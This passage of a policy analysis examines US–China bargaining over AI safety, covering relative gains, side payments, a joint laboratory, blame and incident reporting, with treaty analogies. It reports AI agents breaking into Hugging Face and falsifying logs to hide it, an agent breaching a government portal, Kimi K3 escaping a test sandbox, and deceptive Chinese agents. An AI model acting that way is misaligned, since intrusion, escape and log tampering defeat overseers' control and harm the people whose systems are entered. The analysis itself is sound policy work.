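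How much a rival could gain from shared evaluations, or tests of what a model can do, depends heavily on what they test. Testing a model's ability to attack computer networks may require secrets about those networks, whereas testing for bias or false statements usually does not. Testers looking for dangerous abilities try to get the best possible performance out of a model, and the same techniques can make it more capable. Telling language models to "think step by step" greatly improved their results on many tasks, and some developers later built the instruction into their products. A good test of a dangerous skill also gives anyone who wants that skill a way to measure progress.

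Washington and Beijing plan to discuss sharing tests of advanced systems, which falls in one of the two more difficult areas. They could start with tests for false statements, or with ways to make test results more reliable, and leave out methods for drawing out a model's most dangerous abilities. But those methods would be most useful for the risks that most concern both governments.

Safety work that looks separate from capabilities can also affect the race indirectly. If a new technique made a given level of safety easier to reach, a team in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model could use the gain to become safer or to go faster. Two hostile teams might use much of it to go faster. This is less of a concern with verification, because verification is meant to show each side that the other is keeping an agreement.

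### A joint US–China laboratory

Goldstein and Salib would have the leader close the gap by sharing the most capable models themselves. They think disarmament is a poor guide for AI. A country that builds fewer missiles can spend the money on housing or health care, but a country that gives up frontier models also gives up the science, medicine and wealth they might produce. A model is also easier to share than a missile, because copying it costs almost nothing and the original owner keeps it. If the leader gave its model to its rival, the rival would catch up at once.

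Each side could cheat by sharing an inferior model and keeping its best one secret. Goldstein and Salib therefore propose a joint laboratory that would be the best in the world, so that neither country could do better alone. It would combine a leading American company and a leading Chinese one, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, and both governments would direct their AI investments to it. The laboratory would develop one base model and adapt it into an American and a Chinese version. The two countries would also have roughly equal shares of inference compute, the computing power that runs finished models. Otherwise, one country might be able to run 10,000 times as many copies as the other.

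However, equal models would not mean equal gains, because the leading country would lose its lead, as the plan intends. Suppose that A would reach a capability of 8 and B would reach 5 without the laboratory, and that both would reach 10 with it. A gains 2 and B gains 5, the same gains as in the exchange of safety tests, so A refuses if its k is 1.

Powell's reasoning is more favourable to the plan. If both countries end up at 10, neither can profit from attacking the other, whatever each gained along the way. A state that only wants to be safe could accept that. Goldstein and Salib write that peace means giving up a chance to rule the world, but a leading state might lose more than that. A lead too small for world rule could still help it in negotiations, or protect it if its partner cheated.

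Either country could still cheat. The laboratory's researchers would know its best methods, and Goldstein and Salib see the flow of ideas between the two countries as an advantage. But those ideas could also reach a secret national project, which would start close to the frontier and need only a small improvement to get ahead. To detect such a project, the two countries would still need the verification methods that the laboratory was supposed to make less important.

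Chips are a further obstacle because, unlike software, they cannot be copied for free. An equal split of inference compute would probably require Washington to let China run far more advanced chips, but it tightened the limits in November 2026. The two countries could also gain different amounts of military power from the same model, since one might have better factories or an army that adopted AI faster.

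Goldstein and Salib expect the joint laboratory to develop AI more carefully, because neither partner would fear that caution would let the other win. The model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman supports them insofar as two competitors would become one. But the plan works only while the laboratory remains the best in the world, so the laboratory would still have to race against everyone else. The plan would also give two armed forces access to the most capable models. If those models were hard to control, sharing them would not make them safer.

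A more modest version of the idea would be a shared computer cluster used only for safety research. The partners would pool resources, as European countries do at CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva, and could use the cluster to test methods for verifying how people use computing power. They would still have to guard against misuse and sabotage. But the cluster would not need to be the best in the world, so neither country would have to give up its own frontier laboratories, and the race between those laboratories would continue.

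## When one state would suffer more from the danger

In the exchange of safety tests, B gained more because it had more to learn. The two states can also gain unequally when neither learns anything. If an AI disaster would hurt state A much more than state B, preventing it benefits A more. B would be safer too, but it would give up the advantage it would have had over a weakened rival, so it may refuse to help.

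This can happen only with dangers that both states would survive, because in the total loss discussed earlier B would have no advantage to give up. By Powell's reasoning, B also has little reason to care about that advantage unless it could use A's weakness, for instance by attacking or by winning concessions while A recovered.

### How prevention can favour a rival

Suppose each state can take one precaution, such as holding back a risky kind of model. Each precaution is worth 5 to A and only 3 to B, because A is more exposed, and it costs 4 to the state that takes it. (The numbers are invented.)

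| What the states do | A's gain | B's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Neither acts | 0 | 0 |
| Only A acts | 5 − 4 = 1 | 3 |
| Only B acts | 5 | 3 − 4 = −1 |
| Both act | 10 − 4 = 6 | 6 − 4 = 2 |
| Both act and A pays B 2 | 4 | 4 |

If both states act, A gains 6 and B gains 2. Under Grieco's formula, joint action is then worth 2 − 4k to B, so if the alternative is that neither acts, B refuses once k passes 0.5. If each precaution had been worth 4 to both states, each would have gained 4, and both would have preferred joint action to inaction whatever the value of k.

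B may also refuse because it hopes to free-ride. If A acted alone, A would gain 1 and B would gain 3 without acting, which is more than the 2 B gets from joint action. B therefore has a reason to refuse even if its k is zero. But A might not act alone, because that would put B ahead by 2. Acting alone is worth 1 − 2k to A, so A also stops doing it once its k passes 0.5. If both rivals had a k of 1, neither would act, although joint action would bring them 8 units in total.

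### Paying the less exposed state

A can deal with both problems by offering B a side payment, which is money, technology or a concession on another issue, given to make an agreement acceptable. If A pays B 2 units for acting, each ends up with 4. A gets less than the 6 it would have gained from joint action without a payment, but much more than it would get by acting alone. B gets more than the 3 it would get by waiting for A to act. Because their gains are equal, B can accept the deal however high its k is, as long as it objects only to gaining less than A.

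B might settle for less. If its k is 1 and neither state would otherwise act, any payment above two thirds of a unit is enough. But if B also values being ahead, as Grieco's formula implies, it might hold out for more. With a k of 1, B would value A acting alone at 5, because B would get 3 units plus a lead of 2. B would turn down the payment if it were sure A would act anyway, so A's bargaining position depends on B believing that A might not act.

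The payment also has to depend on B doing its part. If A paid in advance, B could keep the 2 units and do nothing, which would give B 5 instead of 4 and leave A with a loss of 1. If B acted first, A could refuse to pay and keep all 6. Paying in instalments, each after an inspection, would limit what either side could lose. Instalments would suit restraint in training, which a state has to keep up for years, but they require inspections that both sides trust.

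### What could spoil the payment

A and B know the numbers in the table, but real governments can't be sure how exposed they are to an AI disaster, let alone how exposed their rivals are. B has a reason to understate how much it would suffer. If B convinced A that it valued each precaution at only 2, B would seem to gain nothing from joint action, and a payment of 3 from A would seem to make the two equal. In fact B would end up with 5 and A with 3. A has a similar reason to play down its own exposure, since a smaller apparent gain means a smaller payment. But doing so could make it harder for A's government to convince voters that the precautions were worth their cost.

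Payments can add to a rival's power. Suppose A pays with technology that costs it 2 units but is worth 4 to B. A then ends up with 4 and B with 6, so the payment has replaced A's lead with a lead for B, and A refuses if its k is above 2. Advanced chips have this problem. Help in protecting hospitals or power stations from AI agents would be safer to give, though B might not value it enough.

A state that expects to be paid for holding back may also have a reason to start something dangerous so it can be paid to stop.

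A could reduce its exposure instead of paying. If it protected its networks so well that each precaution was worth only 3 to it, both states would gain the same from acting together, 2 each. But A would then lose 1 by acting alone, so each state would be tempted to leave the work to the other. This protection would make A safer whatever B did, but it wouldn't guarantee cooperation.

### How well exposure predicted environmental bargaining

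Governments have long negotiated over environmental dangers that hurt some countries more than others. In *The interest-based explanation of international environmental policy*, Sprinz and Vaahtoranta (1994) tried to predict from two measures which governments would demand strict rules and which would resist them. Ecological vulnerability, or exposure, is how much a country suffers from pollution. Abatement cost is what it would have to spend to cut that pollution, as a share of its national income.

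| | Low vulnerability | High vulnerability |
|---|---|---|
| Low abatement cost | Bystander | Pusher |
| High abatement cost | Dragger | Intermediate |

A pusher suffers badly from the danger and would give up little by taking precautions, so it should demand strict rules. A dragger should resist them, because it would give up a lot to prevent a problem that hardly affects it. An intermediate wants the problem solved but would have to give up a lot to solve it. A bystander could help without giving up much but has little reason to. In the example above, a state like B would be a dragger, while A's higher exposure would make it an intermediate, or a pusher if precautions became less burdensome.

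Sprinz and Vaahtoranta tested the grid on the negotiations that led to the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, and the Helsinki Protocol of 1985, which committed its members to cut sulphur emissions, a cause of acid rain, by at least 30%. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta (2002) later reported in *National Self-interest* that countries largely behaved as predicted on ozone, but only the pushers did on acid rain. Most countries of the other three types were passive in the 1980s and early 1990s, so exposure and cost identified the pushers but did not distinguish well among the rest.

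The acid rain talks also involved disputes over numbers. Britain objected to measuring cuts from 1980 because it could easily have met the target from a baseline in the early 1970s. According to the notes in *The interest-based explanation of international environmental policy*, the British environment department was still willing to sign, but Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher overruled it. A grid that treats Britain as a single decision-maker cannot explain the disagreement between Thatcher and the department.

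According to the notes, governments learned only after the Montreal Protocol that ozone loss was worst near the poles. Their limited knowledge of which states were most exposed may have made agreement easier, since a state that doesn't know it is relatively safe has less reason to hold out for payment.

The grid did less well on climate change. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta report that Ian Rowlands measured the vulnerability and costs of 24 countries and found that 11 behaved as predicted. He expected three kinds of response, so random guessing would have been right about eight times. Schuster (2018), in *Explaining the Negotiating Positions of Countries Within the Paris Agreement*, an undergraduate thesis, found that the approach's predictions of countries' positions were accurate about a third of the time and roughly right two thirds of the time. Schuster also cites two studies in which vulnerability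 did little to explain which countries committed to cutting emissions. Exposure therefore helps predict what a government will want, but not dependably.

None of these tests shows whether governments minded helping a rival. In the grid, each state considers only its own losses and costs, so k is zero. A dragger may resist because the rules are a bad bargain for it, even if it doesn't care what others gain. The payment it demands could help distinguish this motive from reluctance to help a rival. If B in the example expected A to act anyway, it would join for slightly more than 1 unit with a k of zero, but would want nearly 2 if it had a very high k and minded being behind.

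Side payments have played a part in environmental policy. Finland was willing to pay to control pollution in neighbouring parts of Russia because the pollution was damaging Finland. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta suggest that payments work best when they are small compared with the donor's wealth and large compared with the recipient's. That is harder to arrange between the United States and China, because a payment big enough to interest one would be a noticeable cost to the other. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta also expect some draggers to sign agreements mainly to get resources from other countries and then comply very little, which is another reason to make payment depend on results.

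A government's view of its exposure can change even when the danger does not. West Germany changed its policy on acid rain in the early 1980s, when Germans learned how badly it had damaged their forests. A government can similarly change its view of how exposed it is to AI's dangers, and the United States and China have had different experiences of AI so far.

### Whether the United States or China is more exposed

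One argument is that the United States has more to lose because so much of its banking, electricity and health care depends on connected computers. American companies also run the most capable models, so a system that escaped its developers' control might do its first damage in the United States. On this view, China would give up an advantage by helping to make AI safer.

But China also depends heavily on digital systems and is quickly adding AI to them. *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (Cowhig, 2026) reports that more than 500 million people in China had used AI applications by mid-2026. The government's "AI Plus" plan covers factories, farms, medical diagnosis, city management and law enforcement. The number of users is only a rough measure of exposure, though, because a hospital that can return to paper records for a week is less exposed than one that can't, even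 if both use the same software every day. Nobody has compared how well the two countries could cope without these systems in a way that both governments would accept, and each would have reasons to hide its weakest points from the other.

China's leaders are also concerned about their political exposure to AI. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the Minister of State Security, wrote that hostile use of AI could "directly threaten China's political security", according to The Business Times' *China spy chief warns of AI risks as Anthropic CEO urges brakes*. His main concern was that "hostile forces" would use deepfakes, automated accounts and invented rumours to divide Chinese society. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) describes regime security as one of six main risks in Chen's essay.

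An AI disaster may threaten a one-party government in ways it would not threaten an elected one. If a disaster brought down an American administration, its opponents would take office under the same constitution. In China, a comparable crisis could threaten the Communist Party's hold on power, so Beijing might value prevention more than it would if physical damage were the only concern. In that case, China could be state A.

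The minister's essay is only weak evidence that China is more exposed, because he was writing mostly about deliberate attacks, which are not a shared danger in the sense used here. If Beijing mainly feared a deliberate American operation, Washington would not be giving up an advantage by preventing an accident. The essay supports the claim only if a system outside anyone's control could cause similar disorder, as escaped agents could by shutting down payment systems in several cities at once.

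### Xu's doubt about Chinese AI

Eric Xu, the rotating chairman of the Chinese technology company Huawei, has suggested that his country's developers may not have encountered the danger. Reuters' *Huawei's Xu says Chinese AI not powerful enough yet* (2026) reported on 17 September 2026 that Xu said American companies had massive computing power and might perceive risks that Chinese developers could not. According to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper that carried the report, he said Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace" until they "could also feel the risks". He added that the country had to balance developing AI against managing its risks.

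Xu is probably right that American models are ahead in at least one dangerous skill. The British and American government institutes that test AI systems jointly examined Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026. Kimi K3 performed significantly below the most recent frontier models in preliminary tests of cyber capabilities (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026).

But he was talking about what developers can observe in their own models, not how much China would suffer if someone else's model got out of control. If Chinese models are weaker, that mainly reduces China's present responsibility for the danger. Following his advice to speed up would increase that responsibility. It would also benefit Huawei commercially, because Huawei is China's main domestic supplier of the equipment needed to train advanced models.

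The remark still matters for bargaining because a government that shared Xu's doubt would see little value in precautions and could honestly ask for a larger payment than its real exposure justified. Washington would struggle to tell this honest doubt from a negotiating tactic.

Chinese regulators had taken the risk more seriously before Xu spoke. An official safety framework warned in 2024 that future AI might obtain resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). The 2025 version added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence, and in May 2026 regulators told developers to improve their ability to stop AI agents that misbehave. These documents show that officials thought loss of control was worth planning for, but they don't show how likely officials considered it.

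### Chinese models misbehave in tests too

In August 2026 the American cybersecurity research firm Frontier Security said that Kimi K3 had found a way out of a sandbox, an isolated environment for testing software. The model could then access information it was not supposed to have during the test, according to The Standard's *Chinese startup Moonshot's AI model breaks out of testing environment, researchers say*. Frontier's researchers warned that other models with strong reasoning could probably find the same shortcut.

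This was a much smaller incident than the break-ins by American agents earlier in the year. Insurance Journal (2026) notes that Kimi K3 did not try to enter other companies' websites, and that Frontier ran the test itself with free software from the British institute. The escape may reflect a flaw in the sandbox as much as the model's abilities. It still weakens Xu's suggestion that Chinese developers must build more powerful systems before they can see the problem, because Kimi K3 got past a control meant to contain it even though its cyber skills were behind those of the leading models.

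There are other signs that Chinese developers can already recognise the risk. In *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, Thorbecke cites a DeepSeek paper, co-written by the company's founder, which warns that the behaviour of AI agents can be "untrustworthy". She also says that some Chinese agents have behaved deceptively, and she expects more incidents because Chinese companies are investing heavily in agents. That forecast is plausible, but a single escape from a sandbox and a general warning do not show how often Chinese models misbehave compared with American ones.

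Each country's models could also cause harm in the other. OpenAI's agents had already entered an Australian government portal, and the Chinese minister fears something similar. According to The Straits Times, he named two American models, Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as serious risks to China's critical infrastructure. Slower Chinese development would not by itself keep American models out of Chinese networks. An unsafe Chinese model could likewise do damage in the United States. Kimi K3's weights, for example, are public, so anyone abroad can download and modify the model.

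So both countries are exposed, although none of this establishes which would suffer more. Each government also has reasons to doubt what the other says about the danger. Beijing could learn from American incident reports, just as West Germany learned from its damaged forests, but it might dismiss them as part of an attempt to slow China down. Exame's *Chefe de espionagem da China alerta que IA pode ameaçar segurança política* (2026) reports that the state-run Global Times described Dario Amodei's September call for slower development as a Cold War plan to preserve American dominance. Amodei had also asked for tighter controls on chip exports to China, which made the suspicion easier to hold. Beijing would probably be more convinced by incidents that Chinese laboratories found in their own models.

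### Who would pay whom

If both governments concluded that the United States was more exposed, Washington would have a reason to offer Beijing concessions in exchange for restraint. Chips would be an obvious request. Xu said on the day of his other remarks that Huawei could not make enough AI computing equipment to satisfy Chinese demand, according to The Standard, and US export controls have restricted Chinese companies' access to the most advanced chips from Nvidia, an American chip designer, since 2023. But more chips would help China train the models that Washington wanted it to hold back. A tariff concession would add less directly to China's AI capabilities, though it would still make China richer.

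If China turned out to be more exposed than the United States, because a disaster might threaten the party's rule, Beijing would have a reason to make concessions, such as accepting inspections it would otherwise refuse. The inspections would add little to American military power if inspectors saw only what they needed to confirm compliance with the agreement. But by offering them, Beijing would be admitting that it feared an AI disaster more than Washington did, and Washington could use that admission to ask for further concessions.

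## When one state is blamed for the danger

The state with more to lose from a danger has a reason to pay the other to act. But if the other state caused the danger, people usually expect that state to pay for removing it. In the earlier flood example, the family on the riverbank has more to lose, but people would usually expect the family that cut down the trees to pay.

### Whether a payment is a concession or a debt

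Suppose that only one of two rivals, the leader, has a risky frontier model. Making the model safe would cost the leader 4. This precaution is worth 3 to the leader and 5 to the other state, the follower, which is more exposed. (These numbers are invented too.)

| What happens | Leader's gain | Follower's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 0 | 0 |
| The leader acts and the follower pays it 2 | 3 − 4 + 2 = 1 | 5 − 2 = 3 |
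| The leader acts without payment | 3 − 4 = −1 | 5 |

The leader compares each result with the present. It would lose 1 by acting without payment, so it asks to be paid, and a payment of 2 makes both states better off than they are now. The follower may instead compare each result with a world in which the leader had never put it in danger. It would have the full 5 in that world, so it would see the payment of 2 as paying for something it already had a right to. The two governments could accept every number in the table and still disagree about whether a leader that acts without payment is making a concession or only doing what it owes the follower.

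Grieco's formula favors the leader here because it measures gains compared with having no agreement. The more harm a state threatens to do, the more others gain when it stops, and the more it can charge for stopping. Rivalry raises the price further. With a payment of 2, the follower gains 2 more than the leader, so the leader refuses if its k is above 0.5. With a payment of 3, each state would gain 2, but the follower would pay three quarters of the cost of making its rival's model safe.

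Admitting a debt also implies guilt and may invite more claims, so some governments will pay as long as nobody calls the payment compensation.

### When harm runs only one way

The political scientists Ronald Mitchell and Patricia Keilbach argued in 2001 that the agreements states reach depend partly on whether the harm runs in both directions or only one. If two countries pollute each other's air, each can promise to stop as long as the other does. But if one country pollutes a river that flows into another, the downstream country can't respond in kind, so it has to use a different issue to threaten or reward the polluter. Mitchell and Keilbach predicted that if the states reached any agreement at all, victims stronger than the polluter would use sanctions or other coercion, and weaker victims would offer rewards.

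They illustrated this with whaling, the Rhine and the ozone layer. The United States wanted to protect whales and was strong enough to threaten whaling countries with the loss of fishing rights in American waters. The Netherlands was in a weaker position on the Rhine. French potash mines upstream were dumping salt into the river, and in 1976 the Dutch agreed to pay about a third of the cost of reducing the salt. The ozone agreement used both rewards and threats.

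The Dutch case shows that a victim may have to pay even when nobody doubts where the harm comes from, though three examples are too few to show how often the prediction holds. A small country harmed by an American AI model would have similar difficulty putting pressure on Washington. It might have more success putting pressure on the company, which probably wants customers there and has to obey local law to get them.

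The prediction is less useful for the United States and China, because neither is clearly the weaker party. Each has a way to coerce the other. Washington can restrict exports of advanced chips, and Beijing can restrict exports of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics.

### How the ozone treaty handled blame

In 1974 two chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals then common in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone layer, which shields people from the sunlight that causes skin cancer. The United States used nearly half of the world's CFCs. Developing countries used little, but their demand was growing, so an agreement that bound only rich countries might have moved production to poorer ones without reducing the damage. Developing countries argued that they should not face the same limits as those that had caused the problem.

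The Montreal Protocol of 1987 gave developing countries a grace period. Industrialised countries had to halve their CFC use by 1998, while developing countries could increase theirs up to a fixed level for ten years and then had another ten to halve it. Governments also created a fund, initially of 240 million dollars, to help poorer countries comply. Countries that stayed outside the treaty faced restrictions on trade in these chemicals.

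Rich countries could see the Montreal Protocol's fund as a payment for future restraint, while poor countries could see it as something they were owed. The treaty worked without settling which view was right. In *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein notes that critics thought the provisions for developing countries were vague and put off the main questions. But he reports that global emissions of ozone-depleting chemicals fell by over 95%. The vagueness may have helped, since neither side had to give up its account of who was to blame.

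### Why the Senate refused a similar exemption on climate

Governments made the idea more explicit in the 1992 United Nations climate convention, which includes the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities. Under this principle, all countries share a duty to protect the climate, but developed countries should take the lead because they have contributed more to the problem and can afford more. The United States accepted the convention. But when governments adopted a similar principle in the Rio Declaration that year, the United States formally rejected any interpretation that would make it liable.

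The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set emissions limits only for developed countries and those moving away from communism. The United States would have had to cut its emissions to 7% below their 1990 level, while China and India had no limits. In July 1997, before the negotiations ended, the Senate voted 95–0 for the Byrd–Hagel Resolution, which opposed any agreement that would seriously harm the American economy, or that would bind the United States without setting new limits for developing countries over the same period. The Clinton administration signed the protocol in 1998 but never asked the Senate to approve it.

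In 1997, senators demanded that a treaty bind developing countries over the same period as the United States. As Sunstein points out, the Montreal Protocol did not meet that condition. It gave developing countries ten extra years to comply, and the Senate had still approved it unanimously.

### Relative gains or a bad bargain

One possible explanation is that a rival's exemption mattered more on climate. Grundig (2006), in *Patterns of International Cooperation and the Explanatory Power of Relative Gains*, modelled states that care about relative gains when they provide a public good such as a stable climate. He built a similar model for trade, where states can exclude others from the benefits. The models predicted more cooperation on trade and ozone than on climate, and he found that pattern in practice. After reviewing other explanations, he concluded that neorealism applies to climate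 change and that power still has to be part of the explanation.

Sunstein explains the difference between the ozone and climate treaties by what American officials and prominent economists expected each to do for the United States. He does not compare American gains with those of other states.

| Expected effect on the United States | Montreal Protocol (billions of 1985 dollars) | Kyoto Protocol (billions of 1990 dollars) |
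|---|---|---|
| Benefits | 3,575 | 12 |
| Costs | 21 | 325 |
| Net result | +3,554 | −313 |
| Net result if the United States acted alone | +1,352 | −325 |

The ozone benefits are large mainly because the Environmental Protection Agency expected over five million deaths from skin cancer by 2165 without controls, and only 200,000 if countries halved their CFC use. The climate benefits are small partly because, by one well-known estimate, the Kyoto Protocol would reduce warming by only 0.03°C by 2100. Both sets of figures are rough. The agency may have wanted the ozone treaty to look good, and the climate estimates depend on disputed assumptions about future generations and the chance of a catastrophe. But Sunstein is explaining what governments did, so their beliefs at the time matter more than the accuracy of the figures.

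On these numbers, relative gains are not needed to explain either decision. If a rival had received the same benefit as the United States from American action on ozone and paid nothing, it would have gained 21 billion dollars more than the United States, the amount the United States spent. Under Grieco's formula, the United States would still have acted alone unless its k was above about 64. It would have refused the Kyoto Protocol even with a k of zero, because it expected a net loss.

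However, the figures fit Grundig's account as well. A rival exempt from a treaty avoids the costs that others pay, and the Kyoto Protocol would have cost the United States more than ten times as much as the Montreal Protocol, even after allowing for inflation. A government that compared gains would therefore have minded a rival's exemption from Kyoto much more than its exemption from Montreal. Free-riding can also explain why trade agreements are easier to reach than climate agreements. A state that stays out of a trade agreement misses the benefits, whereas a state that keeps polluting still benefits from everyone else's cuts.

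The wording of the Byrd–Hagel resolution also leaves unclear whether the United States minded a rival's gain or only its own losses. The condition about serious harm to the economy concerns America's own losses. The condition requiring new limits for developing countries looks like a comparison with competitors, but a senator who cared only about the United States could have supported it too, because growing emissions from China and India would have cancelled out much of what American cuts achieved. A clearer test would be a treaty that the United States expected to gain from but that would help an exempt rival much more. The Kyoto Protocol was not such a treaty, so its failure is weak evidence that the United States minded a rival's gain.

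Daniel Magraw replied that Sunstein's account played down the differences between the two problems, and that governments may act on climate for reasons other than costs and benefits. Two other critics, Peter Orszag and Terry Dinan, thought the United States would be more likely to act if it saw climate policy as insurance against a catastrophe. Their suggestion is relevant to AI because ordinary forecasts of damage barely cover the outcome that people fear most.

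### Which measure of responsibility to use

On climate, the two sides could not agree on how to measure blame. In 2000 the United States produced 20.6% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions and China produced 14.7%. By 2007 China had become the largest emitter of carbon dioxide. But the European Union and the United States together produced 55.8% of all emissions between 1850 and 2002, compared with China's 7.8%. China could therefore argue that it owed much less, even after it became the largest emitter.

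Sunstein proposes dealing with the two measures separately. Countries would pay into a fund according to their past emissions and pay a further charge on what they still emit. China would then pay less for its past emissions but would still have to pay for its current ones.

The distinction is also useful for AI, though the past matters differently. Carbon dioxide stays in the air for a very long time, whereas a company can shut down an old model if nobody else has a copy. But once a company publishes a model's weights, nobody can recall the copies. American companies contribute most to the danger at the frontier, where developers run new systems whose behaviour they don't fully understand. A company that publishes weights adds to a stock of models that anyone can use or modify for years. Washington and Beijing could each choose the measure that makes the other look worse.

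### What American agents did

The best evidence for blaming American companies comes from the summer of 2026. In July, during a safety exercise, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. They tried to hide the break-in by falsifying logs, according to VOA. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. By comparison, Kimi K3 only escaped from its test environment.

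Given this record, a Chinese negotiator could reasonably ask American companies to disclose their incidents before China discloses anything. The American companies have more to report, and a government needs to know whether someone else's AI agent has entered its networks. Early disclosure would also give Chinese developers warnings to check against their own systems.

The record of AI incidents depends partly on who looks and who publishes. A country whose companies report nothing can appear safer than one whose companies investigate their failures openly. If disclosure leads mainly to blame, companies have a reason to investigate less. A detailed report could also reveal how capable a model is or how its developer protects it, so the country that reports first may give its rival useful information. Washington would probably want China to promise comparable reports, even if China had fewer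 incidents to report.

The China specialist Paul Triolo told VOA that both governments would need national rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on which incidents to report to each other. Triolo thinks one likely trigger is an AI agent getting into websites or other online systems in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

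The choice of reporting trigger would affect which state looks responsible. Under Triolo's trigger, the Hugging Face break-in would require a report and Kimi K3's escape from a sandbox probably would not, so Washington would have done most of the reporting in 2026. Under Chan's, perhaps neither would. A high threshold would spare American companies some embarrassment, but Beijing would hear less about the smaller failures that often come before a large one.

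### Whether Chinese companies spread the danger

American complaints about China concern what happens after someone builds a powerful model. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) describes how these complaints grew after Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. People in Washington argued over whether Chinese companies had distilled leading American models, that is, trained their own models on the American models' answers. Treasury Secretary Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions on Chinese AI companies. China's commerce ministry accused the United States of double standards and AI hegemonism. American officials have also considered extra security reviews of Chinese models, including open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

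Open weights do spread some of the danger. Someone who downloads a model can remove its safeguards, and terrorists would not need to steal Kimi K3, because its weights are already public. But American companies have also released open-weight models, and a less capable open model may be less dangerous than a closed frontier model.

Open models can also help with defence. Xiao, deputy director of a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, writes that an open-source model from the Chinese company Z.ai helped to contain the Hugging Face incident. She has an interest in presenting China as a useful partner, but if her account is right, an American platform dealt with American agents with help from the kind of model that American officials worry about.

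An American official who says that Chinese companies can only copy has a weaker case for saying that a pause would hand China the lead. If those companies keep up mainly by distilling American models, an American pause would slow them too, because they would have less to copy. If they would overtake the United States during a pause, they must be able to make progress without copying, and American companies are less to blame for what they build. The fear of copying and the fear of being overtaken could both be partly right, because Chinese companies might copy now and become independent later.

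Copying also makes responsibility harder to divide. If a distilled model harms someone, the Chinese company that trained and released it is responsible, but part of the model's ability came from an American model. The American developer would say that it never agreed to the copying. A third country might still ask why the developer sold access to a model that was so easy to copy.

If both complaints are sound, each country faces possible harm from the other's AI. American agents could enter Chinese networks, and people in the United States could misuse Chinese open-weight models. By Mitchell and Keilbach's reasoning, the two countries could then make a narrow agreement based on reciprocity, in which each side could stop complying if the other did. They would not need threats or rewards from other issues. For example, American companies might disclose break-ins by their agents, while Chinese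 companies might test their models for dangerous abilities before publishing the weights.

Such an exchange is harder if each side suspects the other of doing harm on purpose. Xiao reports that China's national vulnerability database identified what it called a backdoor in Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and that the Chinese company Alibaba then banned its staff from using Claude at work. The United States has restricted imports of advanced Chinese humanoid robots and internet-connected power inverters on security grounds. Outsiders may be unable to tell a flaw that a developer left by accident from one that a spy agency requested. Even if the two countries exchange promises about accidents, a government that believes its rival is sabotaging it will not treat the next incident as one.

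### Whether the leader's greater responsibility helps

When one state causes most of a danger, fewer governments have to act to reduce it. Suppose each of two states would lose 10 in an AI disaster, and if the leader held back, each would avoid the part of that loss the leader is responsible for. The table shows when the leader would hold back even if its rival did nothing.

| Share of the danger the leader causes | If restraint costs the leader 2 | If restraint costs the leader 6 |
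|---|---|---|
| 50% | It holds back if its k is below 1.5 | It never holds back |
| 80% | It holds back if its k is below 3 | It holds back if its k is below about 0.33 |

If the leader causes 80% of the danger and gives up 2 by showing restraint, it avoids a loss of 8 and gains 6 overall. Its rival gains 8 without giving up anything, so restraint is worth 6 − 2k to the leader. Greater responsibility makes restraint more attractive for any given sacrifice. Unfortunately, the sacrifice is likely to grow with responsibility, because a state that causes 80% of the danger probably does so by having much better models than anyone else, and so has a larger lead to give up.

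The United States did not face this problem with CFCs. It was the largest user of the chemicals, but using them gave it no lasting lead over the Soviet Union. American companies had also begun to find safe substitutes, and Sunstein reports that their position started to change in 1986, apparently for that reason. The closest equivalent in AI would be a way to control frontier models without slowing their development. Washington could then require American companies to use it, and they would keep most of their lead whatever Beijing did. Without such a method, restraint looks more like the Kyoto Protocol did to the Senate, because the sacrifice would be large and immediate while the benefit would depend on other countries.

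The leader's share of the danger may also shrink. China is close enough to the United States to believe it can catch up, and Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official cited by VOA, thinks this complicates any talks on cooperation. If American companies paused and Chinese companies passed them a few months later, China would become the main source of the danger and the United States would have given up its lead for a short delay. The prospect of a similar shift weakened the case for the Kyoto Protocol. One projection had developing countries producing 55% of the world's emissions by 2025, so limits on the countries most to blame in 1997 would have covered a shrinking share of the total.

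This objection is weaker if the pause gives researchers time to make later systems safer, or if China's progress depends on American models. It also supports including China from the start rather than doing nothing. But including China means deciding whether the country that is behind gets extra time to comply, as developing countries did under the ozone treaty.

A single limit on capability for both countries would have a similar effect. The leader would have to stop at the limit, while the follower could continue until it caught up. Xin Qiang's complaint about rules that lock in technological advantages would no longer apply, but Washington would lose its lead, a problem familiar to the senators who voted for Byrd–Hagel. If each country instead froze its models at their present level, the United States would keep its lead, and China would have to accept a permanent disadvantage despite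 having done less to create the danger.

The ozone treaty's exemption suggests something in between. It let developing countries increase their CFC use, but only to a level far below what rich countries had reached. An AI agreement could likewise let Chinese developers move closer to the frontier for a few years without catching up. The United States would keep a smaller lead during that time, but China would want to know what limits would apply afterwards. If the limits then became equal, the United States would only have postponed losing its lead. It might accept that if it expected safety methods to improve in the meantime, or if it thought China would catch up anyway.

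## What nuclear diplomacy shows about comparing gains under a shared danger

The United States and the Soviet Union repeatedly had to decide whether an agreement should preserve one side's lead, shrink it or end it. Their own weapons created the danger of nuclear war, and once both had large arsenals, neither could expect to escape the effects of one. Three episodes show how much each side cared about the other's gains: the failure to agree on international control of nuclear weapons in 1946, the missile limits of 1972, and the measures both took in the 1960s to prevent accidents.

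### Who would disarm first

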